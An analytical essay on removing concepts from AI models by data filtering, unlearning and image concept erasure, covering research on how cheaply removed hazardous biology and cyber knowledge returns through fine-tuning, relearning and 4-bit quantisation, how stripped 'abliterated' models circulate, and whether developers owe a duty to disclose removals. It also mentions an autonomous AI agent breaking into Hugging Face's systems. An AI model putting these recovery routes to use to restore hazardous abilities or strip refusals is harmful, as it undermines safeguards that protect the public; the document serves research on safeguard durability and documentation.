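Even at the largest size, recovery cost less than 80 dollars. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious expense for much larger models, but nobody has tested that. These figures are based on a price of 4 dollars an hour for an H100 chip and exclude the work of finding suitable sequences, most of which are public.

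At 650 million parameters, restoring the viral ability raised the error on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than the filtering had. This increase is small compared with the 0.36 to 0.44 nats regained on viral proteins, but it means that a downstream developer who restores a removed ability should also retest the abilities that were never removed.

The study also found that the removed ability partly returned without any viral data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its agreement with experiments on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of 16 viral experiments, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filtered model probably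 got better at the task in general without learning everything it had missed about viruses. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering was robust to training on Wikipedia articles, but this result shows that it is not equally robust to all harmless data.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single architecture and stopped well short of the original ESM-2's training length. They expect longer training would have increased the effect of filtering. The AI Security Institute calls the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". Researchers at Scale, an AI data company, and several partner institutions likewise report that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models such as Evo 2 and that people can recover it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as slowing or deterring misuse without blocking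 it outright.

### How quickly unlearning comes undone

Unlearning, unlike filtering, may leave much of the knowledge in the weights, where a little training can make it usable again. Researchers can test for this by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and then asking about others that were not in the retraining data. If the model answers correctly, unlearning probably left those facts in the weights.

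Xiao, Xu and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). They trained the model to unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the other 20 per cent. On questions about cyberattacks, the original model scored 57.6 per cent. Unlearning with representation misdirection cut that to 28.7, close to chance, but retraining raised it to 54.6. On hazardous biology, the same method cut the score from 64.0 to 26.7, and retraining raised it to 49.8.

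The researchers argue that unlearning mainly changes a few strong patterns in the model's internal signals. Many inputs share these patterns, so retraining on some of the removed facts easily reverses the change for the rest. The researchers therefore designed a method that changes weaker patterns. In its best combination with other techniques, the score on cyberattacks rose slightly, from 25.9 after unlearning to 31.6 after retraining, and general knowledge hardly fell. So unlearning doesn't have to fail as quickly as it usually does, though this result covers only one kind of retraining.

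### Return after harmless fine-tuning

Unlearned material can also come back after training on data that contains none of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes two earlier experiments. In one, researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, and the model could produce it again after fine-tuning on descriptions of the characters. In the other, Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in MMLU, and training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry undid the removal.

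Subject matter does not easily explain the chemistry result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of the effect to sentence structure (syntax). Training on text structured like the forgotten material changes the weights in much the same direction as retraining on the material itself. *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning methods, varies how closely the new training data relates to the removed material. Training on any of its harmless datasets reversed unlearning to some extent, and datasets that overlapped more with the removed material reversed more of it.

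These findings mean that a downstream developer cannot easily avoid restoring a removed concept by choosing its data carefully. If the developer in the laboratory example had unlearned virology instead of filtering it out, the firm's manuals on bacteria might have restored some of that knowledge because they follow the same format as manuals on viruses. Deleting the chapters on viral tests would not rule this out, and only testing the fine-tuned model would show whether knowledge of virology had returned.

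### Return through compression

Compressing a model can restore removed knowledge without any training data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning methods to language models to remove knowledge of news articles and the Harry Potter books, then stored the weights with fewer bits. With methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove at full precision, and 83 per cent after compression to 4 bits. For one method applied to the books, the figure rose from 13 to about 89 per cent.

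The explanation lies in rounding. Quantisation replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute value in a group of weights. If max|w| is 0.8, then Δ is 0.1 with 4 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5, so compression erases the change. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, and the two values round to about 0.519 and 0.538, which keeps most of the difference.

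Developers often keep the weight changes in unlearning this small on purpose. To avoid damaging the rest of the model, they use low learning rates, which make each adjustment small, and penalise worse performance on the retain sample. Zhang and colleagues point out that common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates no higher than a thirtieth of the peak rate in Llama 3 8B's original training. Larger adjustments survive rounding better but are more likely to damage other abilities. If a developer reports few side effects, rounding may therefore be especially likely to undo the removal.

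Whether compression brings back a removed concept depends on the unlearning method. *KUDA* (2026) presents a method that showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit compression somewhat damaged other abilities. In September 2026, however, Wang, Deng and colleagues reported in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that compression can weaken forgetting more than it weakens general performance. Someone who compresses a model and checks only its general performance could easily miss the weakened forgetting.

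### Accidental return in image models

Suriyakumar and colleagues made the most systematic study of the accidental return of erased concepts in image generators. They applied seven erasure methods to two versions of Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each model on other concepts from the same broad category. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of different celebrities. The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which an automatic classifier found the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning, for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. "Unsafe" covers self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

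| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff appeared to remove objects almost perfectly, but the fine-tuning reversed the removal almost completely. UCE was the most stable. It calculates a direct edit to the weights that connect words with pictures, so that a celebrity's name, for instance, produces a generic person. This works well for concepts tied to particular words but much less well for broad ones such as violence. UCE's figure for unsafe content hardly rose after the fine-tuning because UCE had removed little of that content in the first place, so a measure of durability is of little use without the score just after removal.

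Erased concepts could return quickly. After MACE was used to erase ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 images were enough for the concepts to start returning. Erased concepts also appeared in response to prompts that didn't mention them. For example, after erasure and fine-tuning, one model responded to a prompt for an aeroplane with a car, which was one of the erased objects. Four methods, including UCE, had this fault on at least one test, so a developer who tests only prompts that name the erased concept may miss some failures.

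To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear image model. Fine-tuning changes the weights in certain directions, and the erased concept corresponds to others. If the two sets of directions overlap at all, fine-tuning pulls the model back towards the concept with a strength of at least

2√((1 − α)γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures the overlap, and α is the share of the original picture that remains after the training process has added noise to it. Because of the square root, even a small overlap matters: at γ = 0.01, this lower limit is a tenth of what it would be at complete overlap. In the linear model, some return is therefore inevitable unless the new data has nothing in common with the erased concept. Nobody has proved the same for real generators, which are not linear, and the experiments used standard academic tests on fairly old models.

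A concept that stays erased through harmless training can still return when someone deliberately retrains the model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that 100 steps of retraining largely restored Van Gogh's style in five of six erased models, including one that used UCE. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that objects erased with UCE or ESD came back after light fine-tuning.

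### What a recovery cost measures

A recovery cost is the cost of one way to restore an ability. A determined person would need to spend only as much as the cheapest way costs, and no experiment can identify that way with certainty. If researchers restore an ability for 80 dollars, the cheapest way costs 80 dollars or less, but if they spend 80 dollars and fail, they learn only that this attempt was not enough. O'Brien and colleagues therefore say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave in the worst case.

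The cost of restoring a removed concept includes obtaining the training data. Someone retraining a model on viral proteins can find most of the sequences in public databases, whereas someone retraining a language model on weapons biology might have to collect and check specialist documents. An estimate that covers only chip time could make the two removals look equally easy to reverse.

The success threshold matters just as much. The largest protein model took about three times as much computation to match the unfiltered model at predicting hidden amino acids as at predicting mutation effects. At 650 million parameters, the models had caught up on proteins from human-infecting viruses by the first check, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs of computation (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). They took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to catch up on the group made up mainly of bacteria-infecting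 and unclassified viruses. All these figures are for full recovery, but someone misusing a model might need less, and a 5 per cent return could embarrass an image company.

Even step counts are hard to compare. The protein models processed about 262,000 tokens per fine-tuning step and the *Deep Ignorance* models about 33,000, so the protein experiment's 5,000 steps covered roughly four times as many tokens as the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer who reports only the number of steps leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

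Better measurement would also have limits. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. It also reports that the *Deep Ignorance* models' measured advantage depends on how the test is set up.

### Claims that the tests can support

A developer can make firm statements about its own process, such as which documents it left out or which unlearning method it used, and can report the results of particular tests. For example, another laboratory can check the claim that "the ability did not return to the unfiltered model's level after 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on this dataset" if the developer names the test and gives the scores before removal, after removal and after fine-tuning. If the developer did restore the ability, it can say how much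 effort that took and add that an easier way may exist.

A developer can claim that the removal survives ordinary use only for the kinds of use it has tested. A test at full precision is weak evidence about a 4-bit copy, and a test with Wikipedia articles may not predict what happens with laboratory manuals. Since the developer cannot try every dataset its users might choose, the strongest general claim it can make is that the concept was "not recovered under these tests."

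No set of experiments can establish that an ability has been "permanently removed," because every possible way of restoring it would have to fail, including ways nobody has invented yet. The more modest-sounding claim that "recovery would cost at least 80 dollars" can't be established for the same reason. The upstream developer also cannot promise that products built on its model will lack the ability, because a deployer can supply the missing knowledge by connecting a search tool, even if nobody ever restores it to the weights.

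## The case for a duty to disclose, and the objections

A developer who knows which claims its tests support still has to decide whether to disclose that information. Laws and licences settle this for some developers, but the ethical question comes first because its answer bears on what those rules should require. The argument for a duty to disclose has four premises.

1. A removal can change a model in ways that matter to people deciding whether and how to use it.
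2. The upstream developer knows about the removal, or can measure its effects far more cheaply than recipients can.
3. Recipients who knew about it would act differently, and telling them would cost the developer an acceptable amount.
4. Telling them would prevent more harm than it enabled.

Therefore, the upstream developer should tell them.

The premises are mostly factual, but the conclusion is about what someone ought to do, so the argument also needs a moral principle. A modest one is enough: people who give others something to rely on should warn them of any hidden defect they know about, if the warning takes little effort and is safe to give. This applies to gifts and loans too. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder doesn't have to lend a good one, but should mention a cracked rung. Likewise, a developer may release a free model that is weak in virology, however weak, but should warn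 people about it. The developer has less excuse for silence than the ladder's owner, because it created the defect deliberately.

### Where omission becomes removal

The first premise is the best supported. When Xiao and colleagues used representation misdirection to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, the model's MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 45.5 per cent. When they added a second technique, they removed about as much of that knowledge, but the model scored 63.7 per cent. A company choosing a base model would want to know which version it was getting.

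The objection is that every training set omits something. No developer can list everything missing from its training data, so a duty to disclose every omission would be impossible to meet.

A duty triggered by deliberate removal is much narrower. A developer that lists virology terms and deletes the matching documents can describe that decision in a sentence. But recipients also care about unintended gaps, and gpt-oss-120b's weakness in Yoruba affects a Yoruba speaker whether or not OpenAI intended it. Intent matters because of the second premise, since a developer that set out to remove a subject knows where to look for the damage but may not know about an accidental gap. By the same argument, a developer that has measured a serious accidental weakness should report that too.

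Casper and colleagues note that dataset builders commonly block websites with a lot of adult or toxic content. The builders may want safety, better prose or both, but in any case the model may learn little about contraception. A workable rule is to require disclosure of any filter that selects documents by subject, whatever the motive, but not of filters that only remove duplicates or garbled text.

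*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for undoing the influence of particular examples, and reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. If a developer untrains 500 recipes after a dispute with their publisher, the model will probably be as good at cookery as before, because it learned the same things from other data, and few recipients need to know. Recipients do need to know if the developer unlearns cookery itself.

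At present the duty would apply mainly to filtered language models and image generators with erased concepts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) states that, as far as its authors know, developers do not yet widely use unlearning in publicly released language models.

### Whether recipients could find out for themselves

Anyone can test open weights, so critics can fairly ask why the developer should do it for them. Research on detecting unlearning seems at first to strengthen this objection.

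In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell unlearned models from the originals. They asked both versions of several models the same questions, some about hazardous subjects and some from MMLU. The classifier received either the written answers or the internal signals just before the output. It could detect unlearning with over 90 per cent accuracy even from questions unrelated to the removed material. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models, and Chen and colleagues report that classifiers trained on one model generally worked on others.

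A downstream developer who got a positive result would learn that the model had probably undergone unlearning, but not which subject had been removed. Chen and colleagues could also use statistics of the model's output to judge whether a given question belonged to the forget data, but the tester has to supply the question.

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to identify the removed item itself. They made 258 altered copies of Llama-2 7B, most of which had unlearned a single question and its answer. The main test was to pick the unlearned question from five candidates. The best method with access to the weights was right 99 per cent of the time. GPT-4, given only the model's answers, was right 22.5 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

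The successful method calculates how much training on each question would change the model's weights. It then compares the change in a small set of added weights, which the researchers had used for the unlearning, with the change in all the others. Without this comparison, the method was right only 35 to 41 per cent of the time. A developer who merges the added weights into the rest of the model before publishing it might therefore make the removal much harder to detect.

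Both studies looked for traces of an unlearning step, which filtering does not involve. Their detectors would probably not have helped the firm that built the laboratory assistant.

The firm could instead test the model's knowledge directly, but it would have to cover every subject that the developer might have removed. At 200 questions per subject, testing the 57 subjects in MMLU takes 11,400 questions, and even those subjects are too broad to isolate viral diagnostics. The developer knows what it removed, so it needs perhaps 200 questions and can run the test once for all recipients. A quick multiple-choice test may also mislead, since Fan and colleagues found that such tests can miss serious damage to written answers. Casper and colleagues also report that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical barriers that hinder good-faith safety testing.

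Anyone can test the weights, which is still a reason to want disclosure because testing makes false statements easier to catch. A developer could use cryptographic methods to prove that it left certain data out of training, but Casper and colleagues say the computation is currently prohibitive for large models. Recipients who want to check a developer's account will therefore have to test the model, and disclosure would help by telling them which subject to test.

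### Unread cards and small developers

Many users would never see a warning in a model card, because they download the model with a line of code and don't open the card. Cards also tend to get shorter as models pass from one developer to the next, so the warning may be lost.

A removal statement can still be useful to someone who reads it late. If the laboratory firm's product failed on viral tests, the firm would have a reason to open the card, and a sentence there could save it from buying more manuals or retraining for months. A few readers can also protect many others, since one engineer who reads the card may choose the model for a whole hospital group, and a hosting platform could display removals as a searchable tag beside the licence. But disclosure doesn't help a technician whose supplier never looked, so it is a weaker protection than testing the finished product.

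Companies change models when they know that one cannot help them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), an autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026. The company tried to analyse its logs with commercial frontier models, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model instead. The refusals were obvious, but if the first models had lacked knowledge of cyberattacks, they might have produced a poor analysis that looked like a good one.

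The other half of the third premise concerns the work that disclosure requires. A student who publishes an unlearned model alongside a workshop paper has no compliance staff, and a hobbyist may decide not to publish if there is too much paperwork.

The burden of a disclosure duty depends on what it requires. A developer can describe what it removed and how in about an hour. Developers who unlearned a concept have probably already compared the model before and after, but a hobbyist who filtered the training data can't reasonably be expected to pay for a second training run to measure the filter's effects. A small developer can meet the duty by reporting what it did and what it measured, and by adding "we did not test for side effects" where that is true. Legislators have made a similar allowance by exempting some open models from documentation rules.

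A duty to report only what one already knows rewards people for not investigating. That is tolerable for a hobbyist, but not for a company that cites its filter as a reason open release is safe. Such a company is asking the public to rely on the removal, so it should find out what else the removal did. It could start by training two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, although the protein experiments suggest that this comparison may understate the loss in a large model.

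### Telling misusers what to restore

Someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen might read the removal statement to learn what to train it on. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that once people identify a model as unlearned, they may try to reverse-engineer the removed knowledge.

Naming the removed subject in a disclosure statement gives a misuser little new information, since someone who wants help with virology will soon notice that the model is bad at it. Publishing the removed documents would help a misuser more. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract the filter's keywords from the same biology documents that they later used to try to restore the missing knowledge. A developer who published a similar collection would spare a misuser the work of finding and sorting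 the material for such an attack.

The fourth premise therefore needs checking for each part of the statement separately.

| Part of the statement | Use to an honest recipient | Use to a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Category removed | Shows which subjects to test or avoid | Small, since questioning the model reveals it |
| Measured side effects | Help to decide whether the model suits a task | Almost none |
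| Recovery cost | Shows how far to rely on the removal | Shows whether an attempt is affordable |
| General method | Suggests what further training might undo | Helps in choosing an attack |
| Keyword list or classifier | Shows where the gap begins and ends | Sorts useful documents from the rest |
| Removed documents | Allow someone to restore the harmless part | Supply training data |

Whether to disclose the general removal method is a close call, because both honest fine-tuners and misusers could use the information. Fan and colleagues found that methods such as representation misdirection tend to hold up better when someone fine-tunes the model on unrelated tasks, while methods such as negative preference optimisation tend to hold up better when someone retrains it on part of the removed material. But an honest fine-tuner may have no other way of knowing that ordinary training could undo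 the removal, whereas a misuser can try several attacks.

### Tiered disclosure

Based on the table, one possible compromise is for the developer to publish the category of the removed concept, the general removal method, the measured effects and how hard the concept is to recover. The developer would share the exact data and procedure only with people it has vetted.

*Deep Ignorance* comes close to this. O'Brien and colleagues published the models, the filtering code, the measured effects and how much retraining the models resisted. The document collection behind the keyword list belongs to the makers of the WMDP test, who share it only with people who register. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers for the weights themselves. Developers would release a model more openly only after showing that the risks are manageable. They also point out that the industry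 has no common standard for such decisions. Anyone vetting readers of a removal recipe would face the same difficulty in deciding who qualifies.

Downstream developers would know less precisely what had been removed. The laboratory firm would learn that the developer had filtered out virology, but not whether the filter had caught routine guidance on HIV testing. The firm would also find it harder to restore only the harmless part. The upstream developer could partly make up for this by publishing harmless questions that the model answers badly, which would show where its knowledge is missing without revealing the filter.

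Researchers outside the vetted group could not check the developer's account against the data. This would probably most affect people without well-known employers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative drives their use into less visible channels and deepens the Global South's dependence on foreign providers. Gomes is writing about weights, and documentation is less valuable than a model, but a vetting scheme that recognised only famous universities would exclude many of the same people.

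The upstream developer would have to pay for the vetting and might have to admit publicly that anyone can reverse its safeguard for 80 dollars. People who worry most about misuse would also have to accept that the category and the recovery cost become public, and that a vetted reader can leak the rest.

For hazardous knowledge in language models, these losses seem worth accepting because the withheld material is hard to assemble. The case for withholding is weaker for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are already in public databases. Withholding the list would inconvenience honest users more than it would slow down malicious ones.

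### A person's erased data

Suppose a woman asks a developer to remove information about her old criminal conviction from its model. If the model card names her, every reader learns that there is something to find. The fourth premise fails for her name, and the first is weak because few decisions about using a model depend on what information it contains about one private person. Without identifying anyone, the developer could state that it removes personal data on request and report any effect on general performance.

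Keeping her name out of the card may not be enough. In one test by Deepak and colleagues, the tester had no shortlist, only a set of public figures and 2,878 questions about them, and still found the exact unlearned question in 90 per cent of 30 models. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted data by using models from before and after the deletion, even if the developer retrained the later model from scratch. With open weights, the older version stays in circulation. An attacker would learn which two versions to compare from a release note such as "version 1.1 removes one person's data". Developers can make the note less revealing by handling requests in batches and describing them in general terms, but this does not hide traces in the weights. Deepak and colleagues found that these traces became clearer as they unlearned more facts on the same topic.

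The developer owes the woman a fuller account than it owes the public. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) asked unlearned models equivalent questions in different languages and scripts and found that the degree of forgetting varied substantially. If the developer tested only in English, it should tell her so and not assure her that the information is gone. It should also explain whether it undid the influence of certain documents or tried to stop the model from discussing the conviction at all.

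### Political material

Suppose a developer filters out reports of a government's violence against protesters and publishes the result as a general-purpose model. A textbook company fine-tunes it to summarise modern history, and the model writes fluent summaries that leave out the killings.

All four premises hold here. The gap matters, the developer knows about it, the textbook company would have used another source if it had known, and nobody becomes more dangerous by learning that the material is missing. Disclosure might embarrass the developer or the government, but that kind of harm could not outweigh the company's need to know, so there is no good reason to restrict the details to vetted readers.

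The developer may have acted under an order that also forbids it to mention the removal. Such an order might excuse its silence, but it would not excuse advertising the model as a reliable guide to the country's history. If the developer stayed silent, recipients would have to rely on their own tests. Deepak and colleagues consider it a privacy risk that traces of unlearning can reveal the "internal policies of model creators", but the textbook company would benefit from learning about them. A detection method that threatens the privacy of the woman with the old conviction could also help expose political censorship, if the developer had used unlearning.

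### Models stripped of their refusals

Some third parties take a published model, remove its ability to refuse requests and republish it under a label such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories on the same platform to trace how people alter and redistribute models in this way.

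This removes a behaviour but leaves the knowledge in place, so it is not concept removal in the sense used here. The argument for disclosure still applies. The label lets a company building a homework helper avoid the model, which it might otherwise put in front of children. But the label describes only the intended change. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently. A publisher who has measured such changes should therefore report them too.

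The label also attracts people who want a model that refuses nothing. Tiering cannot prevent this, because the same words that warn other recipients attract these people. Publishers should still label the model, since misusers could get an unlabelled copy anyway, and it would be more dangerous to everyone else. But the duty covers only what publishers owe recipients once they release a model, and meeting it does not make the release acceptable.

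### A suspected removal

Suppose the laboratory firm tests both the model it downloaded and its fine-tuned version, and both do badly on viral tests. The model card mentions filtering for harmful content. The firm suspects, but does not know, that the developer removed virology.

The firm should not present its suspicion to the hospital as fact, because it may be wrong. It can report its scores, add that the original model has the same weakness, and say that it does not know the cause. That is enough for the hospital to keep staff from using the product for viral tests. The firm should also ask the developer, preferably in a public forum where other users can read the answer. How much further it should investigate depends on the stakes, so a supplier of hospital software should test more thoroughly than someone making a recipe app.

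The firm may also have restored part of what the developer removed. Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards without noticing, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. If the firm repeats to its customers the developer's claim that the model lacks knowledge of hazardous biology, that claim may no longer be true.

### What each party should pass on

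A downstream developer should pass on the removal statement it received, with the name and version of the model it describes, and add an account of its own changes and tests. It should keep the original wording, because repeated summarising soon reduces the statement to a vague phrase such as "filtered for safety". The version matters because the upstream developer's results apply only to the weights it tested. Unless the downstream developer has repeated those tests, it should warn that the side effects and the effort needed to recover the removed concepts may have changed. Some licences could require developers to pass on the statement, but the ethical reason for doing so does not depend on a contract.

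A hosting platform can keep the disclosure statement with the files and link each derived model to its parent. It did not make the changes and hosts too many models to verify every claim, so its duty is mainly to preserve the information.

A deployer knows how people will use the product, and should turn the statement into guidance those people can act on. The hospital's technicians need to know not to rely on the assistant for viral tests and where to find the answer instead, but they don't need to hear about keyword filters. The hospital could also have the software send questions about these tests to a specialist.

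If the upstream developer disclosed nothing, downstream parties can pass on only what they have found or suspect, which may be very little. A downstream developer who receives a removal statement and deletes it, however, knows about a gap that its recipients cannot easily see, so the argument for disclosure applies to it just as it did to the developer who made the removal.

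## What documentation records now and what a removal statement would contain

A downstream developer can pass on a removal statement only if someone upstream wrote one, and the usual place for it is the model card. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, with sections for a model's intended use, training data, test results and caveats. Their template asked developers to report performance separately for different groups of people and different conditions, because a good average can hide a failure in one of them. The same reasoning supports reporting performance separately on subjects close to a removed one.

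Hugging Face later adopted the model card as a text file with a header that software can read. Its standard template has sections for bias, risks and limitations, but they are optional and developers often write little in them.

### What the cards of popular models contain

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6 per cent) had a model card and 376 (75.2 per cent) had safety-specific fields. Chae and colleagues object that many safety sections give only general warnings, for example that a model may generate harmful content, and don't describe any test or observed failure.

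The researchers measured how full the documentation was by counting words associated with twelve kinds of risk. This measure is crude because the list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praises a model's coding capabilities would count among the 256 matches. The lists contain no words for filtering, unlearning or erasure, so the survey can't show how often developers disclose a removal.

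Download counts explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of risk-related words in model cards. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of these words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. A firm choosing a base model therefore cannot assume that a widely used one is more fully documented.

### Whether the proposed safety card would reveal a removal

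Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. In its heritage section, developers would name the base model they started from, say whether they merged models, and list any other models that supplied training data or feedback. The alignment provenance section would cover how they trained the model to behave, including whether people or another AI system judged its answers. The safety evaluation section would cover how the model responded to harmful requests, attempts to get round its refusals, and questions about medicine or self-harm. Scores on standard safety tests would be optional, because Chae and colleagues consider it more important to know what shaped a model.

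No field records what the developer removed. The closest is a box marked "content filtering applied", but it is among the questions about synthetic data, meaning training data that another model generated. A box for "post-hoc filtering" seems to concern filters added after training. A developer who had used unlearning to remove a concept could tick "safety-specific tuning" and explain this in the notes, but nothing prompts them to.

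The developer of the base model in the laboratory example could complete the whole card honestly and still tell the firm little more than that it had filtered some content. The medical questions cover whether the model avoids giving a diagnosis without a disclaimer and whether it corrects misinformation, but not whether it knows how soon after exposure an HIV test becomes reliable. The card also excludes performance tests unrelated to safety, so a developer might reasonably leave out a fall in scores on routine virology.

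Two of the card's other fields are closer to what a removal statement needs. One records how much effort it took to bypass the model's safeguards and which method worked best, and a developer could extend it to cover the recovery of removed knowledge. The other lists "known unknowns", and a removal statement should likewise list what the developer did not test.

Under the template, downstream developers may also refer to the base model's card but should not copy it verbatim. A downstream developer can preserve the wording of a removal statement by attaching the original as a dated record of the parent model, then write a new statement for its own model.

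### What five releases disclosed

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss lists the filtered subjects and the source of the filters, but does not link any change in performance to the filtering. Casper and colleagues report that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computation the filtering took, which makes it hard to tell why filtering works in one model and fails in another. They cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective.

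For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to test what a determined misuser might achieve. In biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. The resulting model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results helped OpenAI decide whether to release the weights, but they don't show how much effort it would take to restore a removed concept. The researchers measured how dangerous the model could become compared with others, and browsing could have supplied knowledge that the weights lacked.

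The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model, published evidence that it performed poorly on the viruses they had left out of its training data. After the release, other researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on viral genomes for 2,000 steps to measure how much performance it recovered (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*). Agreement between its predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, approaching that of the original ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. The training took 28.9 hours on an H100 chip and cost about $116 at $4 an hour.

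The weights also contained more than the low starting score suggested. Without fine-tuning Evo 2, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the effects of mutations from Evo 2's internal signals. The probe did about as well as a model trained without the filter. Fine-tuning on viruses from one genus, a group of closely related species, quickly improved predictions for a species left out of the new data. Recovery was harder when the researchers left out a whole genus, and in one case 2,000 steps of fine-tuning brought no significant improvement.

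ESM3-open's developers reported how leaving viral proteins out of the protein model's training data affected its predictions for both viral and other proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and only slightly worse for other proteins. Nobody had tested how well the removal withstood retraining.

It is impossible to tell from Inkling's documentation whether the developer removed anything. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* describes processing that "may include" filtering to remove low-quality data or "to advance safety or other objectives", and the lab's *Training Data Documentation* uses similar wording. Both descriptions would be true whether the developer removed nothing or removed all virology from the training data. In *Inkling*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the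 card much shorter than those he expects from American AI companies and found almost nothing of interest in the data documentation.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling more thoroughly than it described the data. It reports internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, lists tests on versions with their refusals suppressed. These results help someone judge whether Inkling is dangerous, but not whether it has lost useful knowledge.

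The small research model *qwen3.5-2b-rmu-uranium* has the most complete record of the five. The Hugging Face account shirasko used RMU to make Qwen3.5-2B, an open-weight language model, unlearn the concept of uranium, then published the result. The model card lists the base model, target, method, settings and scores. Accuracy on the uranium test questions fell from 76 to 46 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.8 to 56.2 per cent.

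The card also reports a measure called "SimDom", which it doesn't define but which presumably covers similar subjects. On the test questions, SimDom fell from 76 to 46 per cent, the same drop as in accuracy on uranium. On a separate set of training questions, SimDom fell only from 70 to 56 per cent, while accuracy on uranium fell from 76 to 34. The removal therefore looked selective on the training questions but not on the test questions. These scores are all even numbers, as they would be if each set had 50 questions. If so, each test score after unlearning has a standard error of about 7 points, but the card gives no margin of error.

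Accuracy rose to 54 per cent after an attempt to make the model relearn the concept, apparently reversing about a quarter of the loss. The card does not give the number of training steps or the amount of data, so a reader can't tell how thorough the attempt was.

| Model | Target | Method | Side effects | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material | Data filters reused from GPT-4o | None linked to the filter | Worst-case fine-tuning, compared with other models |
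| Evo 2 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Data filtering | Unknown, as there is no unfiltered version | Tested by outsiders: partial return after 28.9 chip-hours |
| ESM3-open | A large set of viral proteins | Data filtering | Little change on other proteins | No test reported |
| Inkling | None named | Filtering that "may" have served safety | None linked to a removal | Worst-case fine-tuning, but no named concept to recover |
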